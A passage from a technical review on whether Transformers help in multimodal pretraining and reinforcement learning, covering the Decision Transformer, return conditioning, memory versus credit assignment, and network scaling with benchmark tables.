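A network that processes text and images with the same weights can become worse at both. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) compares Transformers that share different parts between text and images with models trained on only one of the two. Sharing everything raised text perplexity by 0.27 and made image generation worse. Sharing attention but separating the feed-forward layers lowered perplexity by 0.21 and improved image generation. Separating attention as well removed most of the gain, and separating everything removed all of it.

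This test used very simple data, repeated letters and plain coloured backgrounds, to make the differences easier to see. With ordinary text and natural photographs, adding images raised text perplexity by 0.075 even though the feed-forward layers were separate. Mixing data can therefore help or hurt, depending on how hard the data are.

Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, found less interference in larger runs. A model trained on 520 billion tokens of text and as many of video predicted text slightly better than one trained on the text alone. Adding captioned images made text prediction slightly worse, which they attribute to captions being unlike ordinary text. In the *Physics* experiments, video had raised perplexity by 0.052, but those runs used only a tenth as much text, so training scale may explain the disagreement. Both projects found that separate feed-forward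 layers helped.

*Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) describes a similar compromise in which text and images have their own branches but also share a larger pool of sub-networks. This makes the model bigger but doesn't increase the computation per token.

The timing of the mixing also matters. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* reports a test with a fixed budget of a trillion tokens, in which the initial text-only phase ranged from 0 to 800 billion tokens. The longer the model trained on text alone, the worse it did on most visual tests, while the gains in language levelled off. This favours training on text and visual data together from the start, which doesn't require sharing all the weights.

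### Did Transformers win because they fit language models?

The Vision Transformer may have succeeded because it shares parts with language models. Dosovitskiy and colleagues kept their design close to the language Transformer so that they could use its efficient code almost unchanged. Smith and colleagues saw no strong evidence that Vision Transformers perform better than convolutional networks, but acknowledged that using similar components for several kinds of data may be a practical advantage. When image patches go straight into a language model, that model serves as the image network, whatever its architecture.

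A vision-language model with a separate image encoder only needs vectors of the right width, which any architecture can supply. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla, 2026) swapped the encoder in one such model and kept the rest of the training the same. With encoders pretrained only on ImageNet, the best version of VMamba, a state space model for images, scored 59.3 across all tests, against 52.0 for the best plain Vision Transformer. Its lead was largest at locating the object that a phrase described. Among encoders with further training on object detection, the best of each kind were nearly level, at 60.8 and 60.4, though these models used different image sizes.

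Parts of language models don't always transfer well to images either. Wang and colleagues found that a feed-forward layer common in language models lowered accuracy from 84.2 to 83.7 per cent when they added it to ViT-5. With only the language models' usual way of marking position, the model also could not distinguish an image from a version with its patches in mirrored order.

The Vision Transformer first drew attention for its accuracy in image classification and for pretraining that took relatively little compute. No language model was attached, so the convenience of combining it with one does not easily explain its early success. That convenience better explains why it has remained the usual image encoder since strong convolutional networks caught up. Robot policies built on vision-language models inherit this encoder, whether or not it suits control.

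If compatibility with language networks were the deciding reason to use Transformers for images, image networks should change when language networks do. That has not happened so far in Kimi K3, which combines a Vision Transformer for images with a language part in which most layers are recurrent.

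## Learning to act from recorded data

In 2021, two research groups proposed training an almost unchanged language Transformer on recorded behaviour, because learning from such recordings is much like training a language model. The proposal changed both the training method and the architecture, so later experiments were needed to separate their effects.

### Asking for a score

A model that copies every recorded action will play about as well as the average recording. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, added a label that tells good play from bad. Before each state they inserted the return-to-go, which is the sum of all rewards from that step to the end of the episode:

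R̂_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T

If the rewards in a four-step game were 0, 2, 0 and 1, the returns-to-go are 3, 3, 1 and 1. A program can compute them because the recording already contains the ending. The training sequence is then

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …

where s is a state and a an action. Each item becomes one token, and a small convolutional network first condenses any images. A Transformer with a causal mask reads the last K steps, or 3K tokens. K was 20 for most simulated robots and 30 or 50 for Atari video games.

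At each state token, the model predicts the action that the recorded player took next. For button presses the loss is −ln p, as in a language model. For motor commands it is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded numbers. Chen and colleagues also tried predicting states and returns, but this didn't improve performance.

When the trained model acts, the future rewards don't exist yet, so a person has to supply the first return-to-go. If the person asks for 3 and the model's first action earns 2 points, the program lowers the request to 1 before the next step. For Atari, Chen and colleagues asked for one or five times the highest return in the dataset. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the desired return to a prompt.

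The Decision Transformer copies recorded actions instead of estimating values, which avoids a problem with standard methods. Those methods build each value estimate partly from the next one, so errors spread. In offline learning, the agent can't discover by experiment that it has overrated an action missing from the data. The main rival in these tests, conservative Q-learning (CQL), deals with this by keeping its estimates deliberately low.

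### Predicting the whole recording

In the other 2021 proposal, *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, Janner, Li and Levine rounded every sensor reading and motor command to one of a fixed set of values and gave each its own token. For a robot with 11 sensor readings and 3 motor commands, one step takes 15 tokens, including one for the reward, compared with three in the Decision Transformer.

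The Trajectory Transformer learns to predict every token in the recorded sequences, including states, actions and rewards, so it can forecast both what the recorded player would do and what would happen next. To choose an action, it extends several possible futures step by step, keeping those with the highest sum of predicted reward so far and predicted return-to-go. It carries out the first action of the best one, then repeats the process. This is beam search, a standard method for generating text, except that it ranks candidates by reward instead of probability.

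After 100 steps, the predicted humanoid was visually indistinguishable from the simulated one, while a conventional one-step model had drifted into impossible poses. When the state was fully visible, a version of the model that saw only one earlier step was about as accurate. The longer context mattered more when the researchers hid half of the sensor readings at random. The search could take several seconds to choose an action, too slow to control most machines.

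### The first results

For Atari, Chen and colleagues trained on 1 per cent of the experience recorded from an earlier game-playing agent. Scores in the table are scaled so that random play is 0 and a professional player's score is 100. The third column gives results for the same network without the return labels.

| Game | Decision Transformer | With only the current step | Without returns | CQL |
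|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 73.9 | 138.9 | 211.1 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 13.6 | 17.3 | 104.2 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 85.2 | 111.9 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

The Decision Transformer scored about the same as CQL on three games and far lower on Qbert. Its Breakout score varied by almost 100 points between training runs. The second column is the best evidence in the paper that past steps matter, although each state already included several recent frames. Chen and colleagues suggest that the context may help the model identify which of many recorded players it is imitating.

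The robot tests used D4RL, a collection of recordings from simulated walking and running robots. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert. The Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 on nine datasets, against 63.9 for CQL. But that CQL score came from an older version of the data. On the corrected version, Janner and colleagues list CQL at 77.6, above the Decision Transformer. Their own Trajectory Transformer scored 78.9 or 72.6, depending on how it rounded the recorded values.

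The Decision Transformer had its clearest advantage when rewards came late. Chen and colleagues moved all of the reward to the final step in three datasets from Hopper, a one-legged robot. CQL's scores fell from 111.0, 58.0 and 48.6 to 9.0, 5.2 and 2.0, while the Decision Transformer lost at most about seven points. CQL has to pass information about the reward back from the last step through a long chain of estimates, whereas the return-to-go supplies it alongside every action.

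In another test, an agent had to pick up a key, cross an empty room and then open a door. After training on 10,000 random recordings, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time and CQL 13.3 per cent. Copying only the successful recordings worked 95.1 per cent of the time, so sorting the recordings by outcome was enough, and the test doesn't show that attention was responsible for the Decision Transformer's success. Assigning credit while learning by trial and error is harder, because the agent must first produce some successes.

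### One network for many tasks

Language models had improved greatly when developers trained one large network on many kinds of text. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) applied this approach to 41 Atari games, training models with up to 200 million parameters on about 160 billion tokens of recorded play. The model predicts its own return-to-go, so a person doesn't have to choose one. It predicts a probability for each possible return, raises the probabilities of high returns, and samples from the result. With the paper's settings, a return 12 points higher has its probability multiplied by a factor about 2.7 times as large.

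The largest model reached 126 per cent of human performance, averaged over the middle half of its scores, against 101 per cent for the recordings. Networks trained on a single game scored higher. Lee and colleagues also found that performance rose steadily from 10 to 200 million parameters, while CQL with a convolutional network didn't improve with size. The Transformer's improvement resembles its scaling in language, but the comparison with CQL doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the training methods also differ. Lee and colleagues attribute CQL's trouble to the instability of value learning in large networks. Their model read only four frames at a time, so long memory can't explain its lead.

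DeepMind's Gato, described in *A Generalist Agent* (2022), went further by training one Transformer with 1.2 billion parameters on 604 tasks. It converted text, images, button presses and the joint forces of a robot arm into one stream of tokens, and used the same weights for every task. It reached at least half of the specialist's score on about 450 of them. According to Lee and colleagues, Gato learned only from near-expert recordings and needed an expert's example as a prompt. It therefore shows that one Transformer can imitate experts on many tasks, but not that a Transformer learns any of those tasks better than another network would.

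By June 2025 the Decision Transformer paper had more than 2,000 citations. Much of the later work tried to fix two faults in its training method.

### Luck and skill

Consider a game with a single move. The safe action always gives a reward of 1, while the gamble gives 10 one time in twenty and otherwise 0, for an average of 0.5. In a dataset with 200 recordings of each action, about ten recordings have a return of 10, and all of them are gambles. A model asked for a return of 10 therefore gambles every time and averages 0.5 instead of 1.

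Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the general rule. With unlimited data, a model asked for return g in state s chooses action a with probability

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Here β is how often the recorded players took the action. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.05 / 0.025 = 1 for the gamble and 0.5 × 0 / 0.025 = 0 for the safe action. More recordings or a larger network cannot change the result, because the model has learned exactly what the data contain.

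Asking for 1 instead solves the problem in this game, but one of their examples has no such fix. Suppose a good action wins 19 times in 20 but players chose it only once in 20, and a bad action wins once in 20 but players chose it the other 19 times. The two actions then appear equally often in recordings of wins. A model asked to win therefore picks the good action half the time and wins 50 per cent of its games, whereas always picking it would win 95 per cent. A value-based method can find the good action by comparing the average result of each.

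Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the average return can fall short of the requested one by at most

ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

where ε is the chance that a step turns out differently from usual, α is the share of recordings that reached the requested return, and H is the number of steps. Without chance events the shortfall disappears. This helps explain why the early scores looked so good, because D4RL and Atari are deterministic or nearly so.

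Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, built tests that involve more chance and proposed a remedy called ESPER. The best possible average return on each test is 1. ESPER groups recordings by how the player behaved, and trains the grouping so that it carries no information about how the chance events turned out. It then labels each recording with the average return of its group. In the one-move game, every gamble would be labelled 0.5 and every safe play 1, so the better action would have the higher label.

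| Test | Return-conditioned Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling game | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a partly random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, a puzzle with random tiles | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

ESPER used a Transformer as its policy, but Paster and colleagues found that a multilayer perceptron was enough. Lee and colleagues' way of sampling target returns avoids impossible ones, but it doesn't separate luck from skill.

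### Joining good parts

The second fault appears when the best plan was never recorded from start to finish. For example, one recording goes from A through B and misses the goal, for a return of 0. A second goes from A to D, for a return of 3. A third starts at C, passes through B and reaches the goal, for a return of 10. The best plan from A is to go to B and then follow the third recording.

A value-based method finds this plan because it learns from the third recording that B is worth 10, and so chooses B over D. A return-conditioned model has seen the move from A to B only with the label 0. It goes to D when asked for a return of 3, but has no example to follow when asked for 10.

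Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that such methods can't, in general, combine parts of different recordings, even with unlimited data. In one deterministic example with H steps, the number of recordings needed grows as about 10^(H/2), or about ten billion for a 20-step task. A value-based method needs only examples of the individual steps.

The practical test is AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze and is rewarded only when it gets there. Janner and colleagues report that the Decision Transformer scored zero on all four datasets from the larger mazes and averaged 11.8 overall. Implicit Q-learning, a value-based method, averaged 63.2. When the Trajectory Transformer used that method's value estimates to guide its search, it averaged 84.0, higher than either approach alone.

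Most later fixes also restore the value estimates that the Decision Transformer left out. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) uses them to correct the return labels. *QHyer* (2026) conditions on them directly, in a network that combines attention with Mamba. Transformers may therefore work best on recorded data as one part of a value-based system.

### The same training without attention

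If return labels account for most of the Decision Transformer's performance, a simpler network should do nearly as well with them. In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) trained a perceptron with two hidden layers and no memory to predict the recorded action from the current state and a desired outcome. The table averages their scores over the nine D4RL datasets that the Decision Transformer was first tested on.

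| Method | Network | Use of rewards | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copying | Perceptron | None | 51.9 |
| Copying the best 10 per cent | Perceptron | Chooses the recordings | 74.0 |
| RvS | Perceptron | Desired return as input | 71.7 |
| Decision Transformer | Transformer | Desired return as input | 74.7 |
| CQL | Perceptron | Value estimates | 80.6 |

Copying only recordings selected by their rewards scored 22 points higher than plain copying. The Decision Transformer scored less than one point higher still, and CQL scored higher than all three. On three datasets of random behaviour, CQL averaged 10.1 and the two return-conditioned methods just under 4, so copying works worst when the recordings contain little good behaviour.

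*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) draws the natural conclusion that return conditioning matters more than the Transformer. It adds that the perceptron has a small fraction of the Transformer's parameters. This seems to be wrong, because a perceptron with two layers of 1,024 units has roughly 1.1 million parameters, while a typical Decision Transformer for these tasks has 730,000. Emmons and colleagues also stress that a perceptron needs enough capacity to do well on these tasks.

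The choice of label also made a large difference. In AntMaze, the perceptron averaged 25.6 when given a target return and 53.5 when given the goal's location, compared with 19.8 for the Decision Transformer. This was surprising because researchers had thought that only value-based methods could handle these mazes. However, the goal's location is extra information, and not every task has a goal.

### When copying beats value estimates

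*When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues, 2023) compared the training methods under a wider range of conditions. The table gives each method's average score on D4RL and on a simulated robot arm, where the score is the percentage of successful attempts.

| Recordings | Decision Transformer | CQL | Plain copying |
|---|---|---|---|
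| D4RL, rewards at every step | 77.5 | 83.6 | 38.7 |
| D4RL, reward only at the end | 76.6 | 40.8 | 38.7 |
| Robot arm, made by a learning program, rewards at every step | 89.6 | 35.2 | 57.2 |
| Robot arm, made by a learning program, reward only at the end | 88.2 | 30.0 | 57.2 |
| Robot arm, made by one skilled person | 83.1 | 45.6 | 91.3 |

The Decision Transformer was the safest choice here. It never did much worse than the best method, and it did best when rewards came late or the recordings were of mixed quality. CQL held up better when Bhargava and colleagues combined poor data with strong random disturbances, as the argument about luck would predict. Plain copying did best on a skilled person's demonstrations, which didn't need to be sorted by quality.

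None of this is evidence that memory helps. In the robot-arm tests, the Decision Transformer saw only the current step, so it had no earlier steps to attend to. Also, neither perceptron method in the comparison was trained to copy selected recordings, an approach that had almost matched the Decision Transformer on D4RL in tests by Emmons and colleagues.

Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, added the missing method to the tests with late rewards. They trained both a perceptron and a Transformer on only the successful recordings, or on the best 10 per cent in tasks where success was a matter of degree.

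| Test | Transformer, all recordings | Transformer, selected recordings | Perceptron, selected recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, reward only at the end | 75.4 | 72.9 | 78.2 |
| Robot arm, reward only at the end | 86 | 91 | 89 |

The last two columns are close to a matched comparison of architectures, and their scores are about equal. The five-point gap on D4RL is smaller than the typical variation between training runs. Omori and colleagues report that the perceptron had about half as many parameters as the Transformer and trained in about a third of the time. They conclude that the Decision Transformer is barely preferable for robots that receive exact sensor readings.

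Selecting recordings and using the Decision Transformer both require tuning in the real environment. Chen and colleagues point out that finding the best cut-off for selection means trying policies there, which is one defence of the Decision Transformer, but *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the desired return needs the same tuning. This tuning can be awkward. When Emmons and colleagues trained their perceptron on recordings from one mediocre and one expert walker, requesting a return of 100 produced about 70, and requesting 110 produced about 105.

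### How much came from attention

Attention had almost no detectable benefit in D4RL's simulated robot tests. Each state contains nearly all the information the robot needs, so a longer memory adds little. The gain over plain copying came from using rewards to tell good recordings from bad, which a perceptron can do as well.

Atari provides stronger evidence for sequence models, since the Decision Transformer's score on Pong fell from 106.1 to 2.5 when it was given only the current step. This shows that context helps, but layers other than attention can also use it. In *Decision ConvFormer* (2023), Kim, Lee and colleagues replaced attention with short convolution filters over recent steps, and matched or beat the Decision Transformer on both D4RL and Atari with less computation. Recurrent layers are now a common substitute too. *Decision MetaMamba* (2026), for example, builds its policy on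 a modified form of Mamba.

Algorithm distillation trains a sequence model on the entire learning history of another agent, so that the model can later improve at a new task without changing its parameters. Such a history can span many episodes, so it helps that recurrent models need less computation than Transformers on long sequences. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) argues that Mamba suits many reinforcement learning problems better than a Transformer, partly for this reason.

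The amount of data mattered more than the size of the network in Bhargava and colleagues' Atari tests. Five times as many recordings raised the Decision Transformer's average score 2.5-fold, while adding layers without adding data left the score unchanged or slightly lower. The multi-game agents had far more data, and a larger Transformer did help them. The training method still made a difference at that scale, since the same network scored higher with return labels than without them in 31 of Lee and colleagues' 41 games.

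## Learning by trial and error: memory, value estimates and network size

An agent that learns online has to collect its own training data, and most of the early data is poor. Extra parameters help less under these conditions. Language models improved steadily as they grew, but in reinforcement learning a large network often did worse than a small one. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, give the usual depth as two to five layers for tasks in which the agent receives the state directly.

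### Why a larger network can learn less

The agent's data change as it improves. A simulated walker that can't yet stand records many falls, and once it can walk, it records walking instead. A network with many parameters can fit the falls very closely and then adapt poorly to the new data, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. According to *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), enlarging the network and training it harder both increase the risk. Some teams periodically reset the network's weights, which restores its ability to learn but discards useful knowledge.

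The value network adds a further difficulty, because it learns from its own predictions. For an action a in state s, its training target is

r + γ·Q′(s′, a′)

where Q′ is a slightly older copy of the same network, s′ is the next state and a′ is the next action. Suppose that two possible next actions are each really worth 10, but the network rates them at 9 and 12. The agent prefers the one rated 12. With γ = 0.99 and no immediate reward, the target for the earlier action becomes 11.88 when it should be 9.9, and further training passes the error back to still earlier actions. TD3, a common algorithm for robot control, limits the damage by training two value networks and using the lower estimate.

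*TQL* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) trained Transformer value networks on fixed recordings, with every sensor reading and every motor command as a token. Larger networks performed worse, and in one test the success rate fell from 46 to 6 per cent. Shifting data can't explain the decline, because the recordings were fixed. The larger networks put most of their attention on a handful of tokens.

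To detect this collapse, Dong and colleagues measured the entropy of the attention weights A_j, which is −Σ A_j ln A_j. Four equal weights of 0.25 have an entropy of 1.39, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17. They added a term to the training loss that pushes the entropy towards a chosen target, with a separate strength for each layer. With this term, the largest network did up to 43 per cent better than the smallest across 25 simulated control tasks, while earlier methods got worse as the network grew. Transformers therefore share the general trouble with value learning, but some of it comes from attention collapse, which a small change to the loss can remove.

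### Making a Transformer trainable

Transformers are harder to train online because the data keeps shifting. In *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning*, Parisotto, Song and colleagues (2019) gave agents a standard Transformer as their memory. The agents often did no better than a random policy, even with the learning-rate schedules that stabilize language model training.

Their remedy, the Gated Transformer-XL or GTrXL, changes how each layer passes on its input. In the original Transformer, normalisation sits on the main path and alters the vector at every layer. GTrXL normalises only what enters the attention and feed-forward parts, so an observation can travel from the bottom of the network to the top unaltered. It also replaces the residual sum x + f(x) with a gate modelled on the GRU:

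output = (1 − z)·x + z·ĥ

Here x is the input, ĥ is a candidate vector built from x and f(x), and z contains numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer computes. A bias term keeps z low at the start of training. With a bias of 2 and the other terms near zero, z is about 0.12, so 88 per cent of the input passes through unchanged. Early in training, the agent therefore behaves almost as if it had no memory. Parisotto and colleagues suggest that this helps because an agent must learn to walk before it can benefit from remembering where it has walked.

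One experiment compared a 12-layer GTrXL with a three-layer LSTM on DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds that the agent sees in first person. Both were trained with the same algorithm for 10 billion steps. GTrXL did much better on the levels that need memory and slightly better on those that mostly need quick reactions. In another test, a simulated robot had to discover a secret order of floor pads by stepping on them, then repeat it for more reward. The LSTM did badly on a two-by-two grid and worse on larger ones, even with twice the training, while GTrXL solved the task almost at once. The two networks differed in depth as well as type, so attention may not explain the whole gap.

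Smaller Transformers can train stably without the gates. Kachaev, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, trained a one-layer Transformer with normalisation in the same place as in GTrXL. Training was stable if the policy and value networks had separate backbones, or shared one that only one of them updated. When both updated a shared backbone, the gradients grew without limit and learning collapsed. This also happened with multilayer perceptrons, so attention did not cause this instability.

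Another way around the problem is to have the Transformer first copy a simpler network. In Zelezetsky, Kovalev and Panov (2025), *Accelerating Transformers in Online RL*, a perceptron or an LSTM learns the task while a Transformer copies its actions. The Transformer never quite matched the simpler network during this stage, but it could then continue learning by itself. On a robot-arm task with camera images, this saved eight to ten hours of training. The Transformer also needed only 10,000 to 20,000 stored steps of experience, compared with the usual million.

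### Remembering an event and learning that it mattered

GTrXL's results don't show whether a Transformer helps an agent remember or assign credit, because most tests require some of both. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) defines a separate measure for each ability.

A task's memory length is the smallest n for which the last n observations predict the next reward and observation as well as the entire history does. Ni and colleagues prove that an agent needs no more than these n observations to act optimally. If the state is fully visible, the memory length is at most 1.

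The credit-assignment length at any moment is the smallest number of steps after which the best action has earned more total reward than every other action. Suppose action A gives no reward until the fifth step, when it gives 10, while action B gives 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. A's total first exceeds B's on the fifth step, so the length is 5. The length for a whole task is the longest such delay that an optimal agent encounters. If a game gives a reward only at the end, the task's length equals the length of the game.

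To separate memory from credit assignment, Ni and colleagues used the Passive T-Maze, a corridor that ends in a junction with two exits. The agent sees on its first step which exit is correct, walks to the junction and turns. It receives a small penalty whenever it falls behind schedule, so it finds out immediately if it should have kept walking. The credit-assignment length is therefore 1, while the memory length is the whole episode. An agent without memory can only guess at the junction, so its average return is 0.5 instead of 1.

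In the Active T-Maze, the sign is one step to the left of the starting point, so the agent has to step away from the junction to read it. The benefit comes only on the last step. Both lengths now equal the length of the episode.

The agents used either an LSTM or a GPT-2-type Transformer, with vectors of 128 numbers and one, two or four layers. In the Passive T-Maze, the Transformer succeeded at every length from 50 to 1,500 steps, while the LSTM started to fail at 250 and did worse than guessing. In the Active T-Maze, both failed at 250 steps. At around 100 steps, the Transformer did better than the LSTM and extra layers helped, but four were no better than two.

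Ni and colleagues conclude that credit assignment was the obstacle at 250 steps, since the Transformer could remember a sign for 1,500 steps and did reach the junction. Standard value learning passes information about a reward back one step at a time, and the credit-assignment length is the number of these updates the agent needs. Attention shortens the path from a decision to an old observation, but it didn't help here because it doesn't reduce the number of updates. The Decision Transformer's return labels avoid these updates, but they require completed recordings.

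The 1,500-step result covers only one kind of memory, remembering a single bit. The theorem that Transformers must fail on some partially observable tasks concerns another kind, tracking a state that keeps changing. In a version of the task with images, where the agent had to remember a colour, the Transformer did only slightly better than the LSTM at long delays, and both succeeded about as often as an agent picking one of three doors at random.

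In simulated robot tasks that hide positions or velocities and need only a few steps of memory, the Transformer learned more slowly than the LSTM in most cases. On similar robots, however, Kachaev and colleagues found that their Transformer beat recurrent networks. They merged each observation, the previous action and the reward into one token, which worked better than separate tokens. But they took some of the recurrent scores from another paper, so the comparison wasn't closely matched.

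### Memory that nobody trained

*POPGym* (Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 memory models on 15 partially observable tasks. These include repeating a deck of cards in order, counting how often each card value has appeared, playing Battleship without seeing the board, navigating mazes, and balancing a pole without seeing its position. A perceptron with no memory served as the lower limit, but it was competitive in some of the mazes, where following a wall is a good strategy.

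*Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory* (2023) reports that the GRU did best overall. Ni and colleagues also note that the GRU learned from less experience than a Transformer on POPGym, which fits their own finding that the Transformer's advantage appears when the delay is long.

In October 2026, Wang, He and Jin went further in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* They froze the recurrent memory's weights at random values and trained only the layers around it. They did this with the GRU and with the linear recurrent unit (LRU), a close relative of state space models. Higher is better throughout the table.

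| Test | GRU, trained | GRU, frozen | LRU, trained | LRU, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest delay with perfect recall of one bit (steps) | 128 | 128 | 512 | 256 |
| POPGym, 18 settings | about 0.435 | 0.386 | 0.458 | 0.464 |
| Simulated robots with hidden readings | 842.8 | 772.9 | 831.9 | 791.8 |
| Partially observable games shown as images | 0.676 | 0.643 | 0.624 | 0.694 |

Freezing the GRU lowered the score by 5 to 11 per cent on the last three tests. The frozen LRU scored 5 per cent lower than the trained one on the robot test and at least as well on the other two. The agents with frozen memory had roughly 30 to 55 per cent as many parameters to train as those with trained memory.

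A random memory works because its state still depends on everything the agent has seen. Each number in the LRU's state fades at its own rate. One that keeps 99 per cent of its value at each step still holds about 8 per cent of a signal after 256 steps, while one that keeps 90 per cent holds almost nothing. With a wide enough spread of rates, some number in the state usually still carries the information the trained layers need. Training the small layers that directly follow the memory raised the frozen LRU's POPGym score from 0.392 to 0.464.

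If random weights do nearly as well as trained ones, we can't learn much from these benchmarks about which memory design is best. The exception is the recall test, where training doubled how far back the LRU could recall. Wang, He and Jin also cite earlier work in which frozen networks failed at counting and at adding up evidence. They didn't test a Transformer, so their result doesn't contradict the one from the Passive T-Maze, where the delays ran to 1,500 steps.

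### Perceptrons that gain from size

Attention is not the only route to a larger network. SimBa, from 2024, is a multilayer perceptron made of blocks that compute

h + MLP(LayerNorm(h))

SimBa's network block is a modern Transformer layer without the attention. SimBa also rescales each sensor reading to a mean of 0 and variance of 1, using statistics it updates as the agent learns.

Its successor, SimbaV2, keeps the network's weights and internal vectors at a fixed length throughout training. Lee and colleagues found that these lengths drifted in SimBa, so over time the same learning rate changed some layers too much and others too little. SimbaV2 also rescales rewards and predicts the probabilities of a range of possible returns instead of a single value. After a million steps on each of 57 simulated control tasks, the standard algorithm SAC scored 0.554, SimBa (SAC with better networks)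 scored 0.780, and SimbaV2 scored 0.892.

Lee and colleagues then widened the value network from 0.3 million to 17.8 million parameters. Both SimBa and SimbaV2 improved on seven difficult tasks with simulated dogs and humanoids. On five other humanoid tasks, SimBa stopped improving while SimbaV2 kept improving.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that SimBa performed worse on four of the hardest tasks when it grew beyond about 17 million parameters. As it grew from 4.5 million to 109 million, its internal representation used fewer independent directions. Deleting a large share of the weights at random before training fixed much of this, and in some tasks the resulting networks earned up to 40 per cent more reward than full networks of the same overall size.

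Depth gave larger gains than width, but only with a different learning method. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues trained perceptrons of up to 1,024 layers, with residual connections and normalisation, with reaching the goal as the only reward. Their value network, or critic, learns by classification. Given a state and an action, it has to pick, from a batch of possible goals, the one the agent reached later in the same run. The correct answer comes from the recorded run, so the network doesn't train on its own predictions.

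When the network's depth increased from 4 layers to as many as 64, the agent spent two to five times as long near its goal in robot-arm tasks, and more than 50 times as long in tasks with a simulated humanoid. Performance tended to jump at particular depths. With 4 layers, the humanoid threw itself towards the goal; with 16 it walked there, and with 256 it vaulted a wall. An eight-layer network also beat four-layer networks that were eight times as wide. When the researchers tried the usual value-learning algorithms, SAC and TD3, adding layers beyond 4 either didn't improve performance or made it worse.

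Part of the gain from depth came from better data. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues let one network collect experience while a deep and a shallow network learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was also deep, but both did poorly when the collector was shallow. Greater depth therefore needs an agent that explores well enough to collect useful data. Depth brought almost no benefit when the networks learned from fixed recordings.

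### How the Transformer beat the perceptron in 2025

Kachaev and colleagues appear to contradict this work. They trained perceptrons and Transformers with about 51,000, 320,000, 1 million and 5 million parameters on two simulated MuJoCo robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. They kept the learning rate and the other reinforcement learning settings fixed. The larger perceptrons failed to learn properly, while the Transformers were much less affected by size and scored higher.

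The most likely explanation is that the two networks differed in more than attention. The Transformer had normalisation and residual connections, while the perceptron was apparently the plain stack used in standard TD3 code. SimbaV2's default size is also about 5 million parameters, and it scored 1.6 times as high as TD3 on five MuJoCo tasks, so a well-built perceptron of that size can evidently learn such tasks. The fixed settings may also have suited small networks, and Kachaev and colleagues say that perceptrons scale badly "without careful tuning".

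Their test is therefore good evidence that enlarging an off-the-shelf Transformer is less trouble than adding layers to an old perceptron. It is weak evidence for attention, because both tasks show the full state and so leave little use for it. At their ordinary sizes, the Transformer, the LSTM and the perceptron performed about equally well on such tasks. Running the same four sizes with SimBa-style blocks would show how much of the gap remains. The results of Dong and colleagues also suggest caution, because their Transformers got worse with size until the team controlled the attention weights.

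### Learned simulators

A world model is a network that learns to predict what the environment will do next, so that the agent can practise on predictions instead of real steps. Dreamer, a series of agents by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, uses a recurrent world model, in which a GRU carries a state from step to step. The model predicts the next state and reward, and the policy trains on short imagined sequences. TransDreamer and IRIS, both from 2022, replaced the recurrent network with a Transformer. The Trajectory Transformer, which learned from recordings, in effect did the same.

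A Transformer's exact record of earlier steps should help when a player leaves a room and comes back to it. A recurrent model does a fixed amount of computation per step, which suits an agent that imagines many steps. IRIS also compresses images differently from Dreamer, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of the Transformer.

The scores that Lee and colleagues collected on their 57 tasks include two agents with world models, neither of them a Transformer.

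| Agent | World model | All 57 tasks | 14 humanoid tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Recurrent | 0.397 | 0.022 |
| SAC | None | 0.554 | 0.279 |
| TD-MPC2 | Perceptrons, without memory | 0.749 | 0.710 |
| SimBa | None | 0.780 | 0.606 |
| SimbaV2 | None | 0.892 | 0.776 |

The gap in scores between the two world models is larger than the gap between agents with and without a world model. These tasks give the agent direct sensor readings, so recurrent memory helps little, whereas Dreamer was also designed for images and long games. DreamerV3's average is uncertain by about 0.29 either way. The table doesn't test whether a Transformer makes a better simulator than a GRU.

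### What the benchmarks ask of an agent

Ni and colleagues estimated how much memory and credit assignment common tests require. Some long episodes need very little of either.

| Test | Steps in the longest version | Memory an optimal agent needs | Credit-assignment length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots, velocities hidden | 1,000 | 2 steps | Short |
| POPGym, repeat the first card | 831 | 2 steps | 1 step |
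| POPGym, repeat the whole deck | 311 | Whole episode | 1 step |
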